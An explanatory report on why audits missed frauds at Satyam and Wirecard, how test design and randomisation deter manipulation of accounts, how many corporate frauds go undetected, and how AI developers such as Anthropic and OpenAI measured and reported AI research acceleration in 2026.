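|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas, March 2007 | $108.6m | $11.2m |
| Citibank, a year later | $152.9m | $0.33m |

The SEC said the auditors did not follow up on either difference. During the 2008 audit, a partner from another firm in the network warned the team that its cash confirmation procedures appeared substantially deficient, but the team did not correct them. In the SEC's view, following his advice could have exposed the fraud that summer.

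PW India settled without admitting or denying the findings. It stressed that neither American order had found intentional wrongdoing by its staff (Governance Now, *No intentional wrongdoing in Satyam case, says PW India*, 2011).

In a fuller defence to SEBI, the auditors said the two sets of letters covered different accounts. The banks' direct letters dealt mainly with current accounts and short-term deposits, while the letters that came through Satyam dealt with long-term deposits, which the auditors believed other branches held. They said they had also inspected the deposit receipts, which they regarded as the main evidence. They argued that banks in India often failed to answer auditors and that an auditor is not expected to examine documents for forgery.

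Some of this is fair. A bank letter about one account does not contradict a letter about another, and slow replies from banks are a real problem. But by the auditors' own description, the evidence for the long-term deposits was largely papers that had passed through Satyam. If BNP Paribas had confirmed only $11.2 million, the sensible next step was to ask it about the other $97.4 million.

The auditors also explained why they had considered cash fairly low-risk. They said that Satyam appeared to have strong profit margins, which made a large cash balance reasonable, and that similar companies held as much or more. This was analytical review applied to false figures. Satyam's invented profit made its invented cash look plausible, which gave the auditors a reason to do less work on the largest false item in the accounts.

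Tax records might have helped expose Satyam's false deposits. Indian banks withhold tax on deposit interest, so a company that invents deposits also ends up with tax credits it cannot safely claim. SEBI alleged that the withheld tax Satyam claimed in its return differed from the amounts in its books and audited balance sheet, and that the auditors did not check the withholding certificates. The auditors replied that they had reviewed tax filings for some years and treated them as indirect support for the deposits.

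SEBI also accused the auditors of complicity in the fraud, which they denied. It penalised all 11 firms that used the Price Waterhouse name in India, as BloombergQuint's *The Undoing of Price Waterhouse in the Satyam Scam Case* reported. In 2019 an appeals tribunal set aside the resulting ban on audit work, holding that SEBI had not proved the firms took part. In a separate criminal case in 2015, a Hyderabad court had convicted Raju and nine others, including the two partners who signed the audits. A higher court suspended the sentences while they appealed. Whether or not the partners knew of the fraud, the bank letters would have been harder to forge if Satyam had never handled them.

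### Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard processed card payments and belonged to the DAX, Germany's main share index. It said that partner firms handled payments for it where it had no licence. According to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), Wirecard recorded this business mainly through three firms, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. The partners supposedly owed Wirecard large commissions, and a trustee supposedly held the money in Asian bank accounts as security against customers' claims.

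Satyam's auditors could have written to a bank about an account in Satyam's name. Wirecard had a trustee between it and the bank, so an auditor who wrote to the trustee would get a reply from outside the company, but the bank would have played no part in it. Revenue was similarly hard to verify because the main evidence that the business existed was the partner firms' statements of what they owed Wirecard.

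After the Financial Times questioned the partner business in October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another large audit firm, for a special audit. KPMG reported in late April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue recorded for 2016 to 2018 existed and was correct. The partners had not cooperated fully, and Wirecard had delivered documents late or not at all. KPMG also lacked adequate evidence for about €1 billion in the trustee accounts.

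Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found nothing that would require the company to correct its accounts. But KPMG had been unable to get the evidence that could have shown an error.

### What EY had accepted

EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts up to 2018. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not obtained confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

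The money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines by the time of the 2019 audit. When EY checked with them in June 2020, both banks said the account papers were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. On 18 June the company admitted that €1.9 billion was missing, and it filed for insolvency a week later. All the financial records for the trustee accounts were forged, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

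EY says Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving several parties in different countries, and that even thorough audit work may not uncover this kind of collusion. It also points out that its own 2019 audit exposed the false confirmations. Both claims have some force. But two direct enquiries settled the matter within days, and EY does not seem to have needed any conspirator's cooperation to make them. An earlier enquiry to the Singapore bank would probably have had the same result.

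Germany's audit regulator, APAS, concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from accepting new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks, and fined five individual auditors. EY said it regretted not discovering the fraud sooner.

### The Munich trial

The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other managers began in Munich on 8 December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of filling the accounts with invented revenue and profit for years to keep a loss-making company alive on bank loans. finanzen.at's *Terminprobleme* (2026) reports that the judges narrowed the trial to the ten most important charges in February 2025, but that new matters kept coming up.

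On the 298th day of hearings, 3 December 2026, the presiding judge discussed a timetable that would end with a verdict on 14 January 2027. The prosecution was due to give its closing speech the following week, but the dates could still slip, according to *WDH/Wirecard*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. The agency considers acquittals out of the question after the evidence so far, but the court has not yet convicted anyone.

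Of the three defendants, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, has largely confirmed the charges, and the former chief accountant denies taking part. Braun accepts that there was large-scale fraud but says he knew nothing about it. According to him, the partner business was real, and a group around Jan Marsalek, the sales director who fled in 2020, diverted its profits. In September 2026 the judge said the court had found no sign of real business with the partners or of the diversion Braun describes, finanzen.at reported.

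The dispute matters a great deal for Braun but less for what the auditor could have found. If the partner business was invented, the money never existed, whereas if Braun is right, someone stole it. In both cases it was not in the trustee accounts, and a genuine reply from the banks would have shown that. A check on the partners' revenue would be better at telling the two versions apart, because Braun's implies real merchants and card payments that an auditor could have traced.

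### The rule on electronic evidence

When the PCAOB changed its rules on audit software, it added a duty relevant to both cases, which covers outside evidence that reaches the auditor through the company. The duty is in paragraph .10A of AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, and applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The old text had a general test of reliability but, as the SEC notice on the change explains, did not specify how auditors should treat information that a company received from outsiders and passed on in electronic form.

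The paragraph requires the auditor first to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor then has to either test whether the company modified the information and evaluate the effect, or test the company's controls over receiving, storing and processing it. In October 2025 the PCAOB published worked examples to help firms apply the paragraph, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025).

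At the furniture chain, the rule would cover a spreadsheet of bank transactions that the finance department had downloaded and emailed to the auditor. The auditor could watch someone download the file again and compare the two versions. Testing controls would be a weaker choice if the auditor suspected senior managers of overriding them.

The PCAOB's rules covered Satyam because its shares also traded in New York. If paragraph .10A had existed then, it would have applied to any bank statements that Satyam supplied electronically, but not to paper letters and deposit receipts. It might have led the auditors to ask how they came to receive the monthly statements from the Bank of Baroda's New York branch. That branch supposedly held about three quarters of Satyam's current-account money, and SEBI alleged that the company also had daily statements with the true figures. The auditors said they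 did not know of any daily statements. The confirmation standard already required the auditors to control the bank letters, and they had not followed it.

Wirecard's audits fell under German rules, so paragraph .10A would not have applied to them. A similar German rule would have covered screenshots that Wirecard received from the trustee and forwarded to EY, but not documents that the trustee sent directly to EY. Even where the rule applied, testing for modifications would not catch a false bank statement that the trustee sent to the company and the company forwarded unchanged.

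The PCAOB's revised confirmation standard, AS 2310, addresses the problem more directly. For financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, it requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or get equivalent evidence by directly accessing a knowledgeable outside source's records. Even this rule would have caught Wirecard's missing money only if the auditor had asked the bank rather than the trustee.

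## When the company knows the tests

Auditing standards are public, and so are Benford's law and the weights in the M-score. A finance director also learns from each audit which documents the auditors ask for and the size above which they query items, as at HealthSouth. Someone who plans to fabricate accounts can therefore work out which figures will have to agree.

A long list of tests still makes fraud harder, because each test adds to the fabricator's work and may reduce the gain. The invented purchase at the furniture shop cut the false profit from $100 to $40. If the auditor also compared sales with delivery costs, the bookkeeper would need a false delivery bill, and the profit would fall again. The amount of extra work depends on whether the fabricator knows which tests the auditor will run.

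### Three checks out of ten

Suppose the furniture chain's auditor could run ten checks on sales but has time for only three. Each check compares sales with a different set of records. Head office can falsify any of these sets, but a single mismatch exposes the fraud. If head office knows which three checks the auditor will run, it falsifies those three sets of records and passes.

If the auditor draws the three checks at random, there are 120 possible draws. Head office passes only if all three fall among the m sets it has prepared:

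chance of passing = m × (m − 1) × (m − 2) ÷ 720

| Sets prepared | Draws that head office passes, out of 120 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 10 | 8% |
| 6 | 20 | 17% |
| 7 | 35 | 29% |
| 8 | 56 | 47% |
| 9 | 84 | 70% |
| 10 | 120 | 100% |

If head office prepares six sets, twice as many as a known test requires, it has a one in six chance of passing. The fourth set lets it pass only three more of the possible draws, while the tenth lets it pass 36 more. If all the sets take about the same work to falsify, head office should therefore either prepare all ten or leave the sales figure alone. The random draw makes it prepare for ten checks even though the auditor carries out only three. If it prepares only eight sets and the auditor draws afresh each year, its chance of passing three years in a row is about 10 per cent.

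This only works if head office has to falsify the records before it learns which ones the auditor has picked. Equity Funding's staff waited until the auditors had picked their policies and then forged those files, so the random selection did little to hinder them. An auditor who asks for three sets of records on Monday and collects them on Friday gives the company time to do the same.

The example also assumes that head office can falsify everything. Suppose it can prepare for nine of the ten checks but cannot falsify the tenth, a bank's direct reply about the payments customers have made. Head office then fails whenever the draw includes the bank, which is 30 per cent of the time. If the auditor always writes to the bank and draws only the other two checks at random, head office fails every time, even if it knows about the letter. Auditors should therefore always include the checks that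 a company can't prepare for, and choose at random among the rest so that the company doesn't know which to expect.

### Auditing as a game

People recognised as early as 1933 that a dishonest client could exploit an overly systematic sampling plan, according to a later paper on audit sampling by Fellingham, Newman and Patterson. But the mathematical models of auditing that followed mostly assumed that misstatements occur at a fixed rate whatever the auditor does.

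Fellingham and Newman (1985) instead modelled an audit as a game in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The client's managers choose how much effort to put into preventing errors. The auditor chooses whether to pay for an extra test that reveals the managers' effort, and then whether to qualify the opinion. The model assumes that the two sides know each other's costs and meet only once.

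If the auditor always ran the extra test, managers would always make the effort, and the auditor would be paying for a test whose result was already known. The auditor would then stop testing, and the managers would stop making the effort. For some costs, the only stable outcome is for the auditor to test at random and the managers to make the effort at random, each with a particular probability.

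A simplified version, with fraud in place of low effort, shows where the probabilities come from. Suppose a manager gains $50,000 if false accounts pass and loses $150,000 if the auditor finds them out. The extra test costs the auditor $10,000 and always detects fraud, while missing a fraud costs the auditor $200,000. If the auditor tests with probability q, the manager has nothing to gain or lose from fraud when

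50,000 × (1 − q) = 150,000 × q

which gives q = 25 per cent. If fraud occurs with probability p, the auditor has nothing to gain or lose from testing when 200,000 × p = 10,000, so p is 5 per cent.

Now suppose a regulator doubles the manager's loss to $300,000. The auditor can cut testing to about 14 per cent, but the rate of fraud stays at 5 per cent, because it depends only on the auditor's costs. Halving the cost of the test would halve the rate of fraud. The heavier penalty doesn't reduce fraud here because the auditor can cut back on testing as soon as fraud becomes less attractive. If a rule kept testing at 25 per cent, a manager who committed fraud would lose money on average.

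### When to announce a test

In that game the client knows how often the auditor tests but not whether a test is coming this time. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) argued that it is sometimes better to tell people exactly what the test will cover.

His main illustration is speeding. Suppose the police have ten cars for 100 miles of road, each car covers one mile, and the fine is $200. If drivers don't know where the cars are, speeding on any mile carries an expected fine of $20. Drivers who gain $15 a mile from speeding will slow down everywhere, but drivers who gain $30 will speed everywhere. In the second case, the police would do better to announce which ten miles they are watching, because drivers would then slow down on those miles.

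Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools. A school should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the exam will cover, because they may give up if it could cover anything. Pupils who learn easily will study more of the syllabus if they aren't told.

A policy can also fall between full secrecy and full disclosure. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of heavy surveillance. In the speeding example, the police could announce that all ten cars are somewhere on a particular 66-mile stretch. The expected fine there would rise to just over $30 a mile, so even the drivers who gain $30 would slow down on 66 miles instead of ten. An auditor with too few staff to deter fraud at every branch of the furniture chain could concentrate on a different group of branches each year.

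The comparison with auditing has a weakness, though, because announcing a test helps only if the easiest way to pass it is to act honestly. A driver who slows down for a patrol car really is driving more slowly, and a pupil who studies the announced chapter has learned something. But a company that hears the auditor will compare sales with delivery notes may just forge the delivery notes.

### Giving manipulable figures less weight

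Sometimes the company knows the rule used to judge its accounts, and the reader cannot prevent this. For example, if a bank bases credit limits on reported profit, its customers will work that out. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) studied how much weight the bank should then give reported profit.

In their model the bank sets

credit limit = β × reported figure + a constant

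and the company reports

reported figure = true figure + m × β × gaming ability

Here β is the weight the bank gives the report, and m measures how easy the figure is to manipulate. Companies exaggerate more when the weight is higher. Some are better at it than others, so the bank cannot tell a strong company from one that is good at exaggerating. If all companies exaggerated equally, the bank could subtract the same amount from each report.

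In Frankel and Kartik's example, a bank that expects no manipulation would use a weight of 1. Once companies respond, the bank might lower the weight to 0.7, which fits the data it now receives. The best weight is even lower, about 0.6. The errors below follow from their equations if gaming ability is unrelated to the true figure and varies just enough to produce the weight of 0.7.

| Weight the bank uses | Average squared error (1 = ignoring the report) | Weight that the resulting data would justify |
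|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Taking reports at face value is almost as bad as ignoring them. Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.6 loses some information, but the reduction in exaggeration more than makes up for it.

Keeping the weight at 0.6 is difficult because companies report more honestly at that weight, and the data then seem to justify 0.76. If companies expect the bank to raise the weight, they will exaggerate more. A bank with many competitors may also be unable to keep the weight down, since a bank that underuses good data loses business to those that don't.

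The result depends on assuming that the rules are straight lines, that manipulation produces nothing useful, and that the bank cares only about accuracy. Frankel and Kartik present it as a qualitative point, so the 0.6 is not a discount to apply to real accounts.

### A pass mark above the real standard

An auditor or regulator often has to approve or reject, and can't just give a figure less weight. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) looked for the best test for such yes-or-no decisions. One of their examples is car manufacturers that installed software to reduce emissions only during testing.

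Suppose a regulator wants to approve companies whose true score is at least 50 out of 100. Approval is worth $1 million to any company, and each point of exaggeration costs $100,000. If the published pass mark is 50, companies with true scores between 40 and 50 gain by cheating. The regulator can fix this by setting the pass mark at 60. A company at 49 would then have to spend $1.1 million to pass, so it gives up, while a company at 52 spends $800,000 and passes. Only sound companies pass, although those with true scores below 60 have to cheat to do so. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification.

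This way of getting the right answer burdens many of the companies that deserve to pass. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that rules which give no one a reason to falsify avoid this burden.

When exaggeration is cheaper, raising the pass mark is not enough. At $12,500 a point, a company at 49 can reach even a perfect score for $637,500 and keep $362,500 of its $1 million gain. Under the best test, the regulator approves such a company about 36 per cent of the time without any exaggeration, so the company gains no more by cheating than by being honest. The regulator knowingly approves some bad companies so that they don't all cheat their way to a pass. If exaggeration is cheaper still, the regulator also has to reject some good ones.

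All this assumes that the regulator can't see the falsification. If it can detect how much a company has exaggerated, it can discount a good result accordingly. Detection helps most when falsifying is easy, and when falsifying takes no effort, it is the only way to learn anything useful from the test. Falsifying took Madoff almost no effort, because his programmers could revise the false records until they passed.

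### What to keep secret

These models lead to different advice about secrecy, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what people can do once they know the test. In Fellingham and Newman's model, the auditor may have to be unpredictable. Lazear favours secrecy when a small chance of being tested is enough to deter people, and disclosure when it is not. In the other two models, the company knows the rule from the start, and the protection comes from a lower weight or a higher pass mark.

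Neither of those two models compares an open rule with a hidden one, so neither shows that secrecy is useless. Frankel and Kartik cite a result by Braverman and Garg in which random decisions improve accuracy and reduce the cost of manipulation, but *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) cites a result by Sher that randomising adds nothing under some conditions.

Auditors should probably publish the checks that a company can pass only by being honest, such as direct letters to its banks, and keep secret what they select for the other checks. They should also give less weight to figures that the company can prepare, however well those figures agree.

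### Whether auditors think ahead

To follow this advice, auditors have to think like a manager who expects the audit, and experiments suggest they find this difficult.

Bloomfield (1997) had participants play auditors and managers, and varied how much each side's best choice depended on its guess about the other. When this dependence was strong, the auditors were worse at assessing the risk of fraud. Auditors in that position have to guess what the manager expects them to do, and small errors in these guesses compound.

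Auditors normally spend most of their time on accounts where honest errors are likely, which leaves the low-risk accounts open to a manager who notices this pattern. In an experiment by Bowlin (2011), participants playing auditors made the same mistake, but they moved resources towards the low-risk accounts when prompted to think about what managers would do. A prompt also helped in Brazel's experiments on non-financial measures, so at least some of the problem seems to be inattention.

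In laboratory tests, Fellingham and Newman's model described auditors' behaviour best where it predicted random choices, but it generally failed to predict a significant proportion of what participants did.

A laboratory game is much simpler than an audit. A real auditor also has colleagues and a standard programme to help, but that help doesn't always work. Andersen's team at WorldCom thought of the right kinds of fraud and still didn't change its audit plan.

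### Rules that require surprise

The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the American standard on responding to risk, requires auditors to include "an element of unpredictability" in their choice of procedures from year to year. It gives five examples, most of which would have made at least one of the frauds in the earlier sections harder.

| Example in AS 2301 | Where it could have helped |
|---|---|
| Test accounts that seem too small or safe to need it | Equity Funding's policies, which insurers seemed to have no reason to exaggerate |
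| Vary the timing of tests | WorldCom's entries, which staff made after the quarter ended |
| Pick items below the usual size | HealthSouth's false equipment |
| Arrive unannounced | Luckin's shops, where a count of customers contradicted the reported sales |
| Change which locations to test, and how | HealthSouth's facilities |

The PCAOB's earlier fraud standard stated this requirement in nearly the same words. The requirement is easy to meet because it does not say how large the element of unpredictability must be. An auditor could argue that visiting one different warehouse each year is enough, but those visits would not expose a company that falsifies only its head-office entries.

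The international audit standard on fraud, ISA 240, is becoming more specific about unpredictable testing. The old version required some unpredictability but gave little guidance on what counted. IAASB (2025) announced a revised version in July 2025. According to Ciferi's *Side-by-side comparison*, it expects auditors to change the nature and timing of their tests as well as the size of their samples. That would be better than only checking more of the same invoices, because a company with a complete set of forgeries would pass the larger sample too. The Accountant reported that the revised standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so the first calendar-year audits it covers will be those of 2027 accounts.

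There is little public evidence on whether auditors follow these rules. The SEC chief accountant's 2022 statement, *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, said that PCAOB inspections consistently found weak responses to fraud risk. Some auditors only asked questions when they should have tested details, and others did not test journal entries enough. These findings are about fraud work in general, not unpredictability specifically, but auditors who skip basic tests are unlikely to be adding unpredictable ones.

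Auditors have practical reasons to stay predictable. Repeating last year's programme is cheaper than designing a new one, and the client's staff can have the documents ready. An unannounced visit also strains the client's goodwill, and in most cases the auditors will find everything in order.

### Who exposes frauds

Frauds that pass the planned tests are often discovered in some other way. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has collected its members' cases for 30 years, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. According to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), tips exposed 43 per cent of them, and a typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was discovered.

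CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reported that tips exposed almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method, and that employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* shows a similar pattern. Tips exposed 43 per cent of cases, and 52 per cent of the tips came from employees, 21 per cent from customers and 11 per cent from suppliers. External auditors caught only 3 per cent of cases in an older edition of the ACFE report, according to The American Genius, while 7 per cent came to light by accident.

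These figures are less relevant to false accounts than they look. Most of the ACFE's cases are thefts by staff, with a median loss of $104,000. An outside auditor looking for material misstatements would not expect to find many of them. The cases also come from professional fraud examiners, so the sample leaves out any fraud that a company dealt with quietly on its own.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at large American companies, which are closer to the cases in the earlier sections. Among the frauds revealed by someone other than the company's own management, no single group found most of them. Employees revealed about 17 per cent, the media 13 per cent, industry regulators 13 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

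Having to make more records agree can make a tip more likely, because each extra record may need another person to alter it, and any of those people could talk. If 20 people know about a fraud and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that none of them does is 36 per cent, assuming they decide independently, which is doubtful. At WorldCom many employees knew and apparently stayed silent for years. Computers also reduce the number of people needed, as Madoff's two programmers showed.

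### Frauds that nobody finds

All of these statistics describe frauds that came out. To estimate how many did not, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and the press were looking at them closely, so frauds already under way were more likely to surface there than at other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, then

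share of frauds normally detected ≤ rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

Suppose fraud was equally common in both groups, and that extra scrutiny exposed it at 100 in every 1,000 Andersen clients while normal scrutiny exposed it at 33 in every 1,000 other companies. If the extra scrutiny caught every fraud, normal scrutiny catches about a third. If it missed some, normal scrutiny catches a smaller share, which is why the formula uses "at most".

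*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that about one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and infers that an average of 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud each year. Its weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, the method would understate the normal detection rate. The 2014 draft put detection lower, at one quarter, and fraud higher, at one company in seven. Other research gives similar estimates, although the definitions of fraud and misreporting differ. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* cites a range of 10 to 18 per cent, and *Fraud Power Laws* cites 10 to 22 per cent.

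If two frauds stay hidden for every one that comes out, the best-documented cases may be a poor guide to the rest. Detailed accounts of WorldCom, Satyam and Madoff exist because the frauds collapsed and investigators obtained the records. Madoff's scheme and Equity Funding's needed more and more cash, so they were likely to fail eventually even if they fooled every auditor.

A smaller fraud need not end that way. Suppose the furniture chain invents $3 million of sales in a bad year, then writes off the false receivables a little at a time in the good years that follow. The false balance disappears, nobody has to forge anything after that, and the case never enters a database. Frauds like this could be common or rare, and nobody can tell which from a collection of exposed frauds.

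The selection also distorts the record of each test. Direct enquiries to banks exposed Wirecard's missing money, but they may look more reliable than they are, because nobody can count the companies that bribed a bank clerk and got away with it. A test can also look too weak because it deters fraud. If every auditor wrote directly to every bank and managers knew it, few managers would invent bank balances, and the letters would rarely catch anyone. The low share of frauds that external auditors detect is therefore a poor guide to how many they prevent.

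A better estimate would come from choosing companies at random and examining them far more thoroughly than a normal audit does, as some tax authorities do with a sample of ordinary returns. The sample would include companies that had raised no suspicion, though the examination would still miss any fraud hidden well enough to pass it.

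## What AI developers report about research acceleration

Accounting rules define revenue closely enough for an auditor to say when a figure is wrong. No such rules define the speed of AI research, although AI developers have begun to publish figures on it. AI research acceleration is how much faster a developer's AI research goes because AI systems do part of the work:

acceleration = time the research would have taken without AI ÷ time it took

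If a developer uses AI to finish a research project in six months that would otherwise have taken a year, the acceleration is twofold. The developer can look up how long the project took but can only estimate how long it would have taken without AI, because it did not also do the project that way.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why outsiders might want such a measurement. Faster research would bring the benefits of AI sooner, but also abilities that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Safety research may speed up less than other research, because it is harder to tell whether a safety method works. Governments already need years to respond to a new technology, and AI may not make them much faster. Automation could also reinforce itself, if AI systems help build better ones that then do more of the research.

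### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

Several large developers have safety frameworks, which list the model abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Chan and colleagues summarise the parts of three frameworks that dealt with automated research as of March 2026.

| Framework | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace, achieved in one year |
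| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | "High" level: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Models that could significantly accelerate AI development, for which the company recommends high security |

Only Anthropic defines its threshold as a speed. OpenAI's is closer to a staffing level, and Google DeepMind's does not define "significantly". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, but this requirement does not set a limit.

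Anthropic and OpenAI have since published what appear to be regular measurements of automation. Neither has proposed a level at which those measurements would trigger restrictions on its work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

### Reasons to report too little or too much

Someone who falsifies profit usually overstates it, so an auditor knows which direction of error to expect. An AI developer, however, could have reasons to either overstate or understate acceleration.

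A high figure could oblige the developer to add safeguards under its own framework. It could also persuade a government to intervene, and Chan and colleagues mention fear of this as a reason to understate automation. But the same companies sell AI systems to programmers, so a claim that the system writes most of the company's own code is good advertising, and it may also impress investors and recruits. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results for marketing and recruiting, and perhaps to leave out weak ones.

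The same company can want to show in a risk report that its models are not yet dangerous and in a progress report how much they can do. It may not need to falsify anything to do both, because it can choose a different measure for each report.

No case of falsified acceleration figures appears to be publicly known. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility without citing an example. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, since most of the figures date from 2026 and few outsiders have seen the records behind them.

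### Measures an outsider could compare

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, five of which are especially useful for checking whether a developer's figures fit together. One of the five involves internal inference, the computing power a developer uses to run AI systems for its own work.

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Other causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency: how much less computing it takes each year to reach a given test score | Large gains that last | Better data, larger training runs |
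| Staff surveys: the speed-up that researchers report for each kind of task | Larger reported gains | Novelty, changing expectations |
| Headcount: the number, seniority and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | Funding, the labour market, a change of strategy |
| Distribution of computing among training, experiments, internal inference and customers | Internal inference growing faster than customers' use | Cheaper inference, changes in demand |
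| Capital share: computing as a percentage of all research spending | A rising share | Larger training runs, chip prices, waste |

Each measure is easy to misread. For example, research that Chan and colleagues cite compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A developer that moves to larger runs could therefore report a jump in efficiency without discovering anything new.

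The capital share is simple accounting:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so computing is 75 per cent of the total. If the price of computing rises by a third, that share rises to 80 per cent with no change in who does the work.

Headcount could rise or fall as AI accelerates research. A developer might need fewer researchers once AI does much of the work, but until then each researcher may become more valuable, and the developer may hire more. Surveys can understate acceleration because a researcher who has stopped writing code may no longer think of it as part of the job, and so may not report any time saved on it.

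Chan and colleagues warn that companies would collect most of this data themselves, which would make its accuracy hard to verify. They suggest outside organisations could corroborate the results or run the staff surveys. Companies may also define the same category differently, so figures from two developers may not be comparable. The distribution of computing is one of the more informative measures, but also one of the most commercially sensitive. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing even the amount of computing used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Chan and colleagues favour reporting such sensitive data confidentially to governments.

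Most of the measures also lag behind events. If one human task delays everything else, automating it could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measures.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026

Anthropic published many of its figures in June in *When AI builds itself*. It added an overall judgement in its August risk report and an automation index in September. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the risk report. OpenAI's figures come from its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026).

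| Published figure | What it covers | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote over 80% of the code | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase, as of May | Anthropic |
| 8 times as much code | Lines merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | Anthropic |
| About 4 times as much output | Median estimate by 130 research staff in March, compared with having no AI | The staff themselves |
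| Less than twice as fast | Anthropic's AI research, compared with having no AI | Anthropic's judgement |
| Claude "leads" 26% of the work | Anthropic's AI research and development in August | Anthropic, from internal records |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time of AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation, mid-August | OpenAI |
| Human intervention in over half of successful tasks | Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, over about six months | An AI classifier at OpenAI |

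Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below the staff's estimate. The article also gives two different baselines for the eightfold figure, 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. The choice of baseline makes some difference, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then rose.

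The automation index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that less than 1 per cent of the work was at AL4 in February. By August, more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

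Anthropic rated the work by examining Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard industry method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic also sells the system it is rating, so it has an interest in the rating.

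OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision (Fortune, 2026).

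OpenAI did not publish an overall acceleration factor. It found that each researcher was running more experiments, but noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. It expects overall progress to be slower than the individual measures might suggest. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

### Why honest figures disagree

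Anthropic's staff thought in March that they produced four times as much with AI. Its August report, which covers events up to mid-July, put the acceleration of its research below two. Both can be honest, because speeding up one part of a job does less for the whole. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall acceleration = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

The table takes k as 8, as if eight times the code meant writing code eight times as fast, which is generous.

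| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 4.7 |

If writing code takes half of researchers' time, making it instant would at most double the speed of research. The rest of their time goes to choosing problems, interpreting results and waiting for experiments. Computing power is also a limit, because researchers who prepare four times as many experiments still have to share the same chips.

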